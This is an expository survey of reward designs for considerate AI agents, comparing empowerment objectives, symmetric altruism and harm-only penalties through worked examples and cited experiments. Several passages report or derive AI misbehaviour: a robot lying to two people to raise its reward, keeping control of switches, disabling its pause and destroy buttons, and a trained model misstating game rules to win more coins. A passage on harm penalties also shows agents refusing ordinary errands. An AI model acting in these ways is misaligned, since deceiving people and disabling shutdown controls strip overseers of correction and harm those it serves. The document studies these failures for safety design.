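Setting ξ = 1 protects a person against the gains of one other person, and ξ = 10 protects them against the combined gains of 1,023. Protecting someone against the combined gains of eight billion people would require a ξ of about 33. At that setting, a person with two goals has almost no influence on the reward compared with someone who has only one, so the robot would work almost entirely for whoever has the least power.

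People with many options get much less protection, even when only one other person would benefit. If two people have 20 goals each, the robot will take one goal from the first to give the second two more. If the second person already has 40 goals, the robot will take one from the first only if the second gains at least five.

Heitzig and Potham also describe a version with a constraint, in which the robot helps its current user, perhaps by learning what they want, but may take only actions that don't let long-run human power fall below its present level. Like a harm-only term, this separates helping the user from protecting everyone else. However, the limit applies to everyone's combined power, so gains to other people could still offset a bystander's loss.

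### Shorter menus

A robot that maximizes ordinary empowerment has a reason to offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops earlier because it expects people to make mistakes. Suppose a person faces *k* options and wants one of them. If β measures how reliably they choose better options, they pick the right one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

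Each extra option adds a goal but makes every goal harder to reach. The person's power is greatest at

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options and gives the person 2.4 bits. Five options give 1.8 bits and a hundred give 1.5.

The best list length depends heavily on the robot's estimate of the person's judgement, β. If it estimates β at 1 instead of 3, it offers two options instead of 19. A robot that underestimates someone's judgement will therefore offer them fewer options, and they may have little chance to show that the estimate is wrong. The formula also assumes that people face the whole list at once, but a search box or a few categories might let them handle far more than 19 options.

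The objective can also lead a robot to withhold some options. In another example, the robot can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the person can otherwise reach 100 goals, the robot provides the pill only when it estimates that the probability of the person taking it at any step is below about one in a million.

### A test with one person

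Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid where a locked door separates a simulated human from a green goal square. The robot doesn't know about this goal and treats every open cell as a possible goal. It first learns how a human would act to reach each one, then learns its own policy by Q-learning.

In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The last step is the most telling, because a robot that stayed in the doorway would have blocked the path it had just opened. But opening a door adds so many reachable cells that it would probably score well on other measures of choice or empowerment too, and the test didn't compare them.

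The test also doesn't measure how power is shared, because the grid has only one person. The sum over people has a single term, so the protection for those with few options is never tested. A fairer test would put this robot in Yang and colleagues' grids and check whether the bystander keeps more control. The 2026 paper extends the theory and leaves experiments to later work.

### Lies, spare switches and a destroy button

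Heitzig and Potham identify several ways a robot with this objective might behave badly. One is by misleading people about each other. In their example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. The table shows each person's probability of reaching their goal.

| | Second person cooperates | Second person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First person cooperates** | 3/4 and 3/4 | 1/3 and 1 |
| **First person doesn't** | 1 and 1/3 | 1/6 and 1/6 |

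Each person does best by cooperating only when the other won't. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1, the robot's reward is then −(1 + 9) = −10. If the robot convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and its reward rises to about −3.6. The robot therefore lies to both, which helps one of them but lowers the other's chance of reaching their goal from 100% to 75%.

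A possible remedy is to penalize the robot for any gap between what people believe about others and how those others behave. That would work only if the robot had an accurate measure of people's beliefs.

The robot might also become more powerful than the people it serves. Suppose it opens a series of boxes, each containing ten switches, and people can read the labels on only four switches per box. The robot hands over those four and keeps the other six, because passing on switches that nobody can use would delay the next box. After five boxes, people control 20 switches and the robot controls 30. This can happen even if the robot doesn't seek power, and the reward has no term for how much power it has. The robot would also flip the switches it kept if it had to do so to get the next box.

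The third problem concerns switching the robot off. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. A working button gives the person an extra option, but using it takes away the robot's help, and destruction does so permanently. In one calculation, the person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1% chance of pressing each button at each step. The robot then disables the destroy button no matter how many goals the person could reach alone. If the chance of destruction is only 0.1% per step, the robot leaves that button working as long as the person could reach at least 92 goals without the robot.

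The robot usually leaves the pause button working, but not always. In a similar calculation in the 2026 paper, where the level of power is 100 with the robot and 90 without it, the robot disables the button if it expects the person to use it on more than about one step in eleven. The robot is therefore more likely to disable the button for people who are more eager to stop it.

Heitzig and Potham doubt that all of these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power overall. But the robot uses its own model of people and of its usefulness to judge whether they do. If it overestimates how much it helps, it has a reason to disable the buttons people would use to correct the mistake. Heitzig and Potham warn of a version of this risk, that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

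The list of goals can also be wrong. If it contains ten kinds of coffee and one entry for seeing a doctor, a robot gets more reward for opening a café than a clinic. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximizing this kind of measure can exploit the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham consider avoiding that choice by making every possible state a goal. But then each pattern on a board of useless switches would also count as a goal, and the robot would again have a reason to hand people the board.

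## Harm penalties compared with symmetric altruism

Symmetric altruism adds up other people's values, so a gain for one person can offset a loss to another. Adding up their empowerment has the same effect. A term that penalizes only harm prevents this offsetting, but it gives the agent no reason to help anyone.

### Four actions

A delivery robot passes a neighbour's bicycle. The neighbour's value is 10 if the robot does nothing. The robot can wait, wreck the bicycle for no benefit, wreck it while taking a shortcut that earns three points, or spend a point on pumping up the tyres, which raises the neighbour's value to 15. If *r* is the robot's own reward and *V* is the neighbour's value, the two rewards are

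$$\text{Symmetric:}\quad r + w\,(V - 10) \qquad\qquad \text{Harm-only:}\quad r - \lambda \max(0,\; 10 - V)$$

The table shows the scores, with the best action in each column in bold.

| Action | *r* | *V* | *w* = 0.4 | λ = 0.4 | *w* = 0.6 | λ = 0.6 | *w* = 5 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| Wreck | 0 | 4 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.6 | −3.6 | −30 | −30 |
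| Shortcut | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | **0.6** | −0.6 | −0.6 | −27 | −27 |
| Help | −1 | 15 | **1** | −1 | **2** | −1 | **24** | −1 |

Under both rewards, wrecking the bicycle for no benefit scores lower than waiting at every positive weight. With only one other person involved, the two rewards prevent gratuitous harm equally well.

At a weight of 0.4, the harm-only robot takes the shortcut and the symmetric robot helps. Both subtract 2.4 points for the damage, so the symmetric robot isn't more averse to harm. It helps because that earns it a point, which is better than what it would get from the shortcut. If the tyres were already full, it would take the shortcut too, and both robots would stop taking it at a weight of 0.5. When it can help, the symmetric robot gives up the shortcut at a weight of about 0.36.

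At a weight of λ = 5, neither robot does any damage, but the symmetric robot would give up almost 25 points of its own reward to raise the neighbour's value by 5, while the harm-only robot would give up none. The harm-only robot would still give up up to 30 points to avoid a 6-point loss to the neighbour. A large λ can therefore prevent harm without also making the robot sacrifice much of its own reward to help.

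The difference between the two rewards matters when the designer is unsure of the scale of other agents' values. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that agents may earn rewards on very different scales, and that the caring coefficients may be hard to adjust to correct for this. If the neighbour's values are ten times too large, a weight of 0.5 works like a weight of 5. The symmetric robot then makes wasteful sacrifices, while the harm-only robot only becomes more careful.

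A designer can also use both weights, subtracting λ for each point of loss and adding *w* for each point of gain. Harm-penalized utility has this form, with a higher weight on harm than on benefit. With λ = 5 and *w* = 0.4, the robot pumps up the tyres, never takes the shortcut, and gives up at most 2 points for a 5-point gain.

### A second person

Suppose there are two neighbours, each with a value of 10, and the robot can move a shared bicycle rack from one house to the other. This changes their values to 4 and 18 and has no effect on the robot's own reward. By moving the rack, the symmetric robot gains 2*w* and the harm-only robot loses 6λ.

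The first neighbour's loss is gratuitous harm, since it does nothing for the robot's own task. Symmetric altruism therefore allows gratuitous harm whenever somebody else gains more than the victim loses, and raising *w* strengthens the incentive. A harm-only term prevents such harm at any positive λ, as long as the term compares each person with their own baseline.

But that protection also means that a slight loss to anyone can block a change that helps everyone else enormously, unless the change also advances the robot's own task. If moving the rack changed the values to 9.9 and 1,000, the harm-only robot would still leave the rack alone, because moving it would lower the robot's reward by 0.1λ and add nothing.

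### An agent that already wants others to lose

Selection on relative performance could produce an agent that values other agents' losses. Suppose such an agent's reward contains the term −σ*V*, where σ is the strength of its spite. Adding symmetric altruism gives

$$r - \sigma V + wV = r + (w - \sigma)\,V$$

The two terms merge into one. If *w* is greater than σ, the agent prefers a higher *V* at every level. If *w* is smaller, the agent is still spiteful, but less so. This is why Villin and Dimitrakakis can describe an agent's attitude to others with a single number. They also assume that this number is the same for everyone the agent deals with.

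A harm-only term doesn't merge with spite in this way:

$$r - \sigma V - \lambda \max(0,\; 10 - V)$$

Below the baseline of 10, each further point the other agent loses changes the spiteful agent's reward by σ − λ, so the spiteful agent has no reason to cause such losses if λ is greater than σ. Above the baseline, the harm-only term is zero, so each point the other agent loses still raises the spiteful agent's reward by σ.

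With σ = 0.3 and a weight of 0.6, the terms about the other agent add up as follows:

| Other agent's value | With symmetric altruism | With the harm-only term |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | −4.8 |
| 10 | 3 | −3 |
| 15 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The agent with the harm-only term does best when the other agent is exactly at the baseline. If something is about to raise the other agent's value from 10 to 15, the spiteful agent will give up to 1.5 points to stop it. Setting λ to 1,000 would not change this.

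An inaction baseline removes part of this problem. Sending away the courier in the earlier kitchen example then counts as a loss, so the agent has no reason to cancel improvements that would have happened anyway. It still has a reason to prevent improvements that would result from its own work, for instance by choosing a way of doing its task that helps nobody.

Another form of malice is harm seeking, the term Richens, Beard and Thompson use in *Counterfactual harm* for an agent with a negative λ. Such an agent values others' losses relative to the default but does not object to their gains, and a large enough harm penalty cancels its motive completely. A reward based on the margin of victory is different because it falls when a rival gains as well as rising when a rival loses.

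Symmetric altruism removes both kinds of malice, but the designer has to guess how strong they are. The weight *w* must be above 1 for an agent that cares only about the margin (σ = 1). If the designer sets *w* to 1.5 and the agent isn't spiteful, it will make the wasteful sacrifices that any weight above 1 allows. Setting λ higher than necessary doesn't cause such sacrifices.

### The doll and the key

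Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compare their formulas in the experiment with six agents who share a doll but use different doors. Each agent loses a point per step. The first agent learns where to leave the doll, weighting its own reward by 1 and the term about others by 10.

With only its ordinary reward, the agent takes the doll away. Under the symmetric expected-return formula, it puts the doll as close as possible to most of the agents. Under the worst-case formula, it minimizes the distance to the furthest agent. Under the harm-only formula, it leaves the doll in place to avoid a loss to the sixth agent.

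Suppose six agents are equally likely to come next, and moving the doll would save five of them a step but give the sixth an extra one. At a weight of 10, moving it raises the symmetric term by 10 × 4/6, or about 6.7 points, and lowers the harm-only term by 10 × 1/6, or about 1.7. The harm-only agent therefore leaves the doll in place, which spares the sixth agent the extra step but keeps the other five from saving one.

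The doll experiment illustrates the formulas but doesn't measure how much harm each one prevents. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report where the agent puts the doll, but not the resulting gains and losses for the six agents. The first agent also never competes with the others, since they enter separately.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' other experiment on caring uses Craft-World, a grid based on the video game Minecraft. Two agents, one after the other, have to make a box. Each needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. The preprint describes training the first agent at 700 settings of the caring coefficient α₂, from 0 to 7.

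At a setting of zero, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make its box. At low positive settings, the first agent returns the key on its way out, which takes little or no extra effort. At higher settings, it carries wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent and leaves the key near the entrance. At those settings, the average reward of the two agents has fallen.

Leaving extra wood subtracts 12 points from the first agent's reward, plus the steps it takes. If this saved the second agent four steps, then under symmetric altruism the first agent would start doing it at a coefficient of a little over 3, and the pair would lose at least eight points between them. A harm-only agent would have no reason to do more than restore things exactly as they were, and no wood was waiting at the factory to begin with, so it would never carry any there. It could still waste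 effort on restoring things, for instance by taking ten steps to put the key back when that saves the second agent only four.

The Craft-World experiment and the comparison of rewards in the four kitchen scenarios both used the symmetric formula, so their results support taking other agents into account but don't show whether it is better to ignore gains to them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention in the preprint that they saw the same trend under their other formulas as the coefficient increased, but they give no figures.

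In another version of Craft-World, both agents act at the same time. The second agent follows a fixed routine and waits for the key if it has to.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

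Returning the key loses the first agent one point and saves the second 90, so it is worthwhile if the coefficient is above 1/90. Letting the second agent go first takes eight points from the first agent and gives the second eight, so it is worthwhile only if the coefficient is above 1.

A harm-only agent would probably make the same choices at the same weights. If the second agent would score −25 alone in the environment, and that score is the baseline, the losses in the three rows are 98, 8 and 0, and the thresholds are again 1/90 and 1. The two rewards differ only by a constant when no action can raise anyone above the baseline, so an experiment can distinguish them only if it gives the agent a chance to do so.

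### Agents that can harm each other

In all of these experiments, only one agent learns. No published experiment appears to compare a harm-only reward with symmetric altruism in a setting where several learning agents can harm one another.

The closest study is *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023). Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds of simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

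One type of agent received the sum of both players' payoffs, which is symmetric altruism with *w* = 1. Another type lost five points whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received zero reward. By the end of training, neither type exploited anyone in any of the three games, and the two types always cooperated with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish opponents exploited both types every time.

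The result is a tie, but it doesn't answer the question about harm-only rewards, because the penalty applies to an act regardless of how much the opponent loses. The penalized agent's reward also excludes its own payoff, so defecting brings no gain for the penalty to outweigh.

A harm-only reward based on the opponent's payoff could produce quite different behaviour in the same game, depending on the baseline. The table covers a single round and leaves out effects on later rounds.

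| Baseline for the opponent's payoff | What the harm-only agent does |
|---|---|
| What they would get if the agent cooperated | Always cooperates if λ is above 0.5 |
| What they would get if the agent defected | Always defects |
| 2 points, the payoff when both defect | Cooperates with cooperators if λ is above 1, and defects against defectors |

With the first baseline, defecting always takes two points from the opponent and earns the agent one, so the agent behaves like a symmetric altruist with the same weight. With the second, cooperating counts as helping the opponent rather than avoiding harm, so the agent has no reason to do it. With the third, the agent is penalized for leaving a cooperator with 1 point, but not for reducing a defector's score from 4 to 2.

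In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, on a similar Prisoner's Dilemma. They used the same two kinds of reward and added a third, which combined the model's own payoff with a three-point penalty for defecting against a cooperator. This third reward is the closest of the three to a considerate reward that counts only harm, because the model can profit by defecting.

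Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, models with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often overall, but they learned not to defect against a cooperator. When two models trained against each other, those with the combined reward and those rewarded for the total payoff both defected slightly more.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games. Models trained with only the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator, though they mostly defected after the opponent had done so. Models trained on the total payoff cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where players have to defect to get the highest total. These models may have just learned to cooperate, since that was the best policy in the only game they trained on. Their failure shows that training on a total doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue the total in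 other games, but it isn't evidence that the total is a bad objective.

The penalty can be computed from the opponent's last move alone, while the total requires both players' payoffs. A true harm-only term would lose this advantage because it requires the opponent's value and a baseline.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) introduces a reward-sharing method that combines altruism with fairness. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier research had listed measuring social harm among general reinforcement learning agents as an open problem.

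A direct test could use a game like Gathering, where players collect apples and can remove a rival with a beam. It would need some additions:

- **Opportunities:** Players should be able to do harm for nothing, harm for profit, help at a loss, and help one player at another's expense. Without the last two, the rewards may produce the same behaviour.
- **Rewards:** Agents would train with their own reward alone, symmetric altruism, a harm-only term, or separate weights on gains and losses. Some would also start with a spiteful term of known strength.
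- **Measurement:** The simulator would replay each episode with the agent doing nothing, and record every other player's losses and gains separately.
- **Comparison:** The same number for *w* and λ doesn't mean the same degree of caution. Researchers should train at many weights and compare the harm done by agents that collect equally many apples.

The other players' values change as they learn, so the program would have to keep re-estimating them. A further variation could mix pro-social and anti-social learners, as *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) does. In that study, some kinds of moral agents steered selfish ones towards cooperation. A harm-only agent might have less of this influence, because it gives others no benefit beyond avoiding harm to them.

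### Would a harm penalty stop an agent from doing anything?

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) doubts that an AI forbidden to cause any harm could act at all, since every action affects many later events and some of those effects will probably be harmful.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, make a similar case about people. Many moral views hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Driving to the shops changes who meets whom and when, and the consequences spread for centuries. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument adds that we have no reason to expect these indirect effects to do more good than harm. If the harms count for more than the benefits, MacAskill and Mogensen conclude, people should do as little as possible.

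The same arithmetic applies to a harm-only reward. Suppose a robot's errand earns it three points and also affects a thousand strangers, leaving half of them 0.01 points better off and half 0.01 points worse off. The symmetric term is zero because the gains and losses cancel. The losses alone add up to five points, so with λ = 0.6 the penalty is three points and the errand is no longer worthwhile. With a million strangers, the penalty would be 3,000 points.

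Errors in the robot's estimates have a similar effect even if nobody is harmed. If each estimated change in value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average apparent loss is about 0.04 points per person, because the penalty counts errors that look like losses and ignores those that look like gains. For a hundred people, that adds up to four points of apparent harm. If inaction is the baseline, doing nothing never incurs this penalty, since the robot compares a state with itself.

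One reply is that a penalty, unlike a ban, can be outweighed by benefits. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* describes a view on which harms count for more than benefits, but only by a limited factor. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to save three but permissible to kill one to save billions. A robot with a harm-only term would also need some weight on benefits to make this trade-off, because saving billions adds nothing to its reward unless that is its task.

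Limiting the extra weight on harm doesn't defeat the paralysis argument. If an errand's indirect effects include 1,000 points of benefit and 1,000 points of harm, and harm counts one and a half times as much as benefit, the indirect effects total −500, which outweighs the three points gained from the errand itself.

In the drug example from *Counterfactual harm*, setting the harm penalty λ to 100 lowered the best dose by only about a tenth, so a heavy penalty needn't lead to inaction. But the example included only effects on the patient and left out the thousands of small effects on strangers that make inaction a problem.

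A more promising reply is based on what the agent can foresee. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores a view that treats behaviour differently if, judged beforehand, it doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm. A harm-only term based on expected returns already works similarly. If the robot can't tell which strangers will gain and which will lose, its errand leaves each stranger's expected return unchanged, so the penalty is zero.

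This solution has the drawback already seen with treatment 2. A term that leaves out unpredictable losses also leaves out the deaths of patients who would have recovered untreated. The designer has to count both these deaths and all the accidental effects of an errand, or count neither.

Another possibility is to change the baseline from inaction to normal activity, so that a delivery robot could make its usual rounds without a penalty. But any departure from the usual route would also change who meets whom. If the robot were penalized for every such effect, it would never leave that route, whereas with the inaction baseline it would never move.

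D'Alessandro's definition of safety rules out only "undue" harm. A safe AI may cause mild inconvenience, or choose the least harmful option when every option does some harm. He leaves open where the line should be. A designer could ignore losses below a certain size, but small losses can add up. Ignoring anything under 0.01 points per person would let a robot take nearly 10,000 points in total from a million people without penalty.

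MacAskill and Mogensen favour accepting a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the distant future. A reward based on this duty would put a heavy weight on other people's gains, so the agent would make large sacrifices to help them. A harm-only term was meant to avoid such sacrifices.

There is also a practical argument for tolerating some inaction from AI systems. D'Alessandro notes that safety measures are usually reversible, while extreme harms often aren't. If a delivery robot refuses too many errands, its owner can lower λ. This fix works less well for a robot whose job is to call an ambulance, because the patient may die before anyone adjusts the setting.

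## Other agents that respond, compete or make threats

Most of the methods so far treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed policies. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues made this assumption deliberately, because a robot can't compel people to cooperate. But people who share a kitchen with a considerate robot will notice what it does. If the robot always closes the fridge, a housemate who used to close it can save a step by leaving it open.

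If another agent learns, its policy depends on how others treat it, so a value function that was once accurate may become wrong. The acting agent's behaviour then affects what others will do later as well as how well off they are now.

### Altruists among selfish learners

Experiments show that learning agents exploit altruistic ones. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5, a small language model, on a game in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

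The total is highest when the player who values the coins more takes all of them, which gives each player an average of 50 points per round. The table shows the measured averages for selfish agents, altruistic agents (trained on the sum of both players' rewards) and reciprocating agents (trained with a method explained below).

| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
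|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Altruistic | Altruistic | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Altruistic | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocating | Reciprocating | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocating | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocating | Altruistic | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a selfish player, the altruistic agent earned 10 points less than a second selfish agent would have. But it was rewarded for the two players' total, which is 68.1 points when only one of them is selfish and 55 when both are, so its reward still favoured giving.

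The reciprocating agents learned by a method called Advantage Alignment. An agent's advantage at a step is how much better its action turned out than it could have expected. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*¹. Advantage Alignment adds a term containing the other agent's advantage, *A*²:

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

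Here β sets the strength of the added term and γ is the discount factor. The number multiplying *A*² works like a caring coefficient that can change sign. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, if the agent's only earlier advantage was −2, one step ago, the coefficient is −1.62 and training favours actions that hurt the other agent. If that earlier advantage was +2 instead, training favours actions that help the other agent.

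When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed reciprocating one, the new agent learned to cooperate. But two of the eight training runs meant to produce reciprocating agents produced greedy agents instead. The method also requires both agents' rewards during training.

Earlier papers also tried to build agents that resist exploitation. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built agents that start by cooperating, respond to exploitation and try to return to cooperation afterwards. The learner in *SA-IGA* (2018) adjusts how much weight it gives to social outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to defect against a selfish opponent.

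Punishing selfish agents takes effort, so an agent can cooperate and leave the punishing to others. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) describes this as a second-order social dilemma. In its simulations, cooperation became fragile again when agents could take advantage of others' willingness to punish.

A harm-only reward also penalizes punishment, which deliberately lowers another agent's value, unless the baseline already includes retaliation. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, a harm-only agent defected against defectors when the baseline was the payoff from mutual defection. Such an agent should be harder to exploit than a symmetric altruist, but Piche and colleagues didn't train one.

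### Competition

Sometimes one agent can succeed only if another loses. Suppose two courier firms compete for a contract worth six points. The rival has a value of 10 with the contract and 4 without it. If the acting agent takes the contract, its scores under symmetric altruism and a harm-only reward are

$$6 - 6w \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6 - 6\lambda$$

Either agent still tries to win, as a selfish one would, when the weight is below 1, but refuses to win even a fair contest when it is above 1. This result is calculated from the formulas, not found by experiment. A large λ can therefore make an agent useless in a competitive job, although it looked fairly harmless when the agent could do its job without hurting anyone.

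Customers may benefit from the competition. If they gain three points when the acting agent wins, the symmetric score becomes 6 − 3*w*, and the agent competes at any weight below 2. The harm-only score doesn't change, because it excludes the customers' gain.

A designer could exempt losses that fair competition would cause. If losing a fair contest would leave the rival with a value of 4, the baseline becomes 4 instead of 10. Winning fairly then carries no penalty. If the agent also sabotages the rival's vans and lowers the rival's value to 1, the loss is 3, and at λ = 5 the penalty is 15 points. The agent can compete at any λ, but a high λ still discourages sabotage.

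This exemption has a loophole. If the agent doesn't bid, the rival keeps the contract and a value of 10. The agent could then do six points of damage to the rival's vans without penalty, because the rival would still be at the baseline of 4. To prevent this, the designer has to exempt only losses caused by the bidding itself, much as path-specific harm excludes selected effects of an action.

When the winner is uncertain, the penalty also depends on when the rival's value is measured. Suppose each firm would win half of all fair contests, so the rival's expected value under fair play is 7. If the designer measures the rival's value after the contest, an honest win by the agent leaves it three points below that baseline. If the designer measures expected value beforehand, fair play leaves it at 7 and incurs no penalty, while rigging the contest lowers it to 4. But an honest improvement in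 the agent's service also lowers the rival's chance of winning, so the designer still has to decide how good a competitor the reference policy should be.

### Threats

An agent that cares about another's losses gives the other agent something to threaten it with. Suppose another agent has a value of 10 and will let it fall to 4 unless the acting agent pays it two points. The payment would raise its value to 12. With a weight of 0.6, the scores are:

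| Response | Agent's own reward | Other agent's value | Symmetric altruism | Harm-only, initial-state baseline | Harm-only, refusal as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −2 | 12 | −0.8 | −2 | −2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 4 | −3.6 | −3.6 | 0 |

The symmetric agent and the harm-only agent with an initial-state baseline both pay. If refusal is the baseline instead, a value of 4 no longer counts as a loss, so the harm-only agent refuses. These results and the others about threats below come from derivations, not experiments.

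The other agent can demand more than two points. At the same weight, the harm-only agent with an initial-state baseline hands over up to 3.6 points. The symmetric agent hands over up to 9, because it also counts those points as a gain for the other agent. At a weight of 1 or more, there is no limit to how many points the symmetric agent will hand over.

The same threat can work repeatedly. Five payments of two points total 10, more than the six points of harm from carrying out a single threat. Yet each payment looks worthwhile if the agent considers it separately and treats the other agent's policy as fixed. The other agent loses six points if it carries out the threat, so it has no material reason to make one unless it expects payment. An agent known for refusing would therefore face fewer threats.

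Refusal is a poor baseline when the other agent's need is real. A sick neighbour's value might fall from 10 to 4 without medicine worth two points. These numbers are the same as in the threat, so a harm-only agent that uses refusal as its baseline ignores the neighbour too. Adding a weight on gains would make the agent help, but would also make it pay threateners again, because payment raises the other's value by eight points relative to refusal, which is worth 4.8 at a weight of 0.6.

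To separate the two cases, the agent has to know why the value would fall. One way to find out is to consider what would happen if everyone knew that the agent never paid. The neighbour would still be ill, but the other agent would have no reason to make its threat and would keep its value of 10. Using that imagined world as the baseline wouldn't work, because once someone had made a threat, refusing would again count as a six-point loss and the agent would pay. The comparison is useful only for recognizing threats, which the agent could then exclude from its harm term.

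A harm-averse agent may also make threats itself. Suppose it threatens to make someone lose six points unless they hand over two. If they comply, the agent gains two points and receives a penalty of 1.2 at λ = 0.6, for a net reward of 0.8. Carrying out the threat would give it −3.6, so the penalty makes the threat less credible to anyone who knows the agent's reward. But the agent still benefits from a successful threat whenever λ is below 1.

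### Envy and spite in other people's values

People can care about how others fare, and some want others to do badly, as the antisocial minority in *Inferring Hidden Motives* did. An agent that adopts other people's values also adopts these preferences.

Suppose a symmetric altruist gives everyone the same weight *w*, and four neighbours each lose 0.3 points of value for every point a fifth neighbour gains. Giving the fifth neighbour one point changes the altruist's reward by

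$$w\,(1 - 4 \times 0.3) = -0.2w$$

The altruist now has a reason to keep the fifth neighbour from gaining anything, and even to harm them. With only one envious neighbour, the result would have been +0.7*w*. An attitude that does little damage when one person holds it can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour when enough people share it.

A harm-only agent has a different problem, because anyone who envies it can block its work. If a task earns the agent three points but lowers an envious neighbour's value by 0.9, the penalty at λ = 5 is 4.5 points. The penalty exceeds the reward, so the agent gives up the task, even though doing it wouldn't touch the neighbour or anything they own.

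These are also derivations. A designer could leave the envious part out of each person's value, but would first have to separate it from the rest. Counting the states someone can reach avoids the problem because the count doesn't depend on what they want.

### Exaggerated values

People have an incentive to exaggerate if an agent relies on their reports. A symmetric altruist with a weight of 0.4 gives up to two points so that someone else gains five. If that person says the gain is 15, the altruist gives up to six.

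Piche and colleagues found a related form of deception in the coin game. They trained a small model to maximize its own reward against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that didn't learn during the experiment. The small model sometimes misrepresented the rules. In their example, it has scissors and the larger model has rock, but it says that scissors beat rock and that it therefore values the coins more and should get a larger share. The larger model, set to low reasoning effort, accepted such claims. Over training, the small model's reward rose and the larger model's fell.

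Piche and colleagues saw a similar pattern against GPT-5 nano, though in only one training run. Neither opponent had been trained with an altruistic reward for this game, so the experiment is about general cooperativeness rather than a particular harm-averse reward term. It does show that an agent rewarded only for its own points can learn to overstate its needs.

### Values on different scales

Honest values can also be hard to compare. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a loyal partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. An agent that compares the raw numbers would conclude that the betrayer fared worse.

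Demir and colleagues propose measuring each agent's reward against its own range:

$$\text{normalized reward} = \frac{x - L}{H - L}$$

Here *x* is a running total of the agent's recent rewards, with older rewards counting less, and *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest values of that total so far. The same idea, applied to the prisoners' possible sentences, gives a prisoner who betrays a loyal partner a score of 1 and the partner a score of 0.

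They also tested what happens when agents with different rewards compare themselves with each other. Ten agents harvested apples and could fire a beam to remove one another from the game for 25 steps. Five earned 0.5 points per apple, and the other five earned 1.5. Some agents had a reward based on social value orientation, which here penalized them for any difference between their own rewards and the others' average.

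Both groups fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting them, since this narrowed the gap in rewards. Mohamed and colleagues had raised the concern that inequity aversion creates this incentive, and this experiment shows it in a related method. With inequity aversion itself, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the others collected the remaining apples.

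The modified version of social value orientation removed the difference in how long the two groups spent out of the game. Besides adding range normalization, it lets the designer give stronger social incentives to agents with more influence and lets agents learn about distant agents' rewards from nearby agents. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from normalization.

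Symmetric altruism adds rewards instead of comparing them, so it gives no agent a reason to close gaps between them. But it is still sensitive to how each agent's rewards are scaled. In the apple game, an agent maximizing the raw total would leave apples for those who earn 1.5 points from each, even if the others needed them just as much.

Normalization would prevent someone from gaining influence by multiplying all their reported values by ten, because their range would grow by the same factor. They could still gain influence by claiming that their second-best outcome is as bad as their worst. The method also treats every person's range as equally important, even if one person's worst outcome is a late parcel and another's is death.

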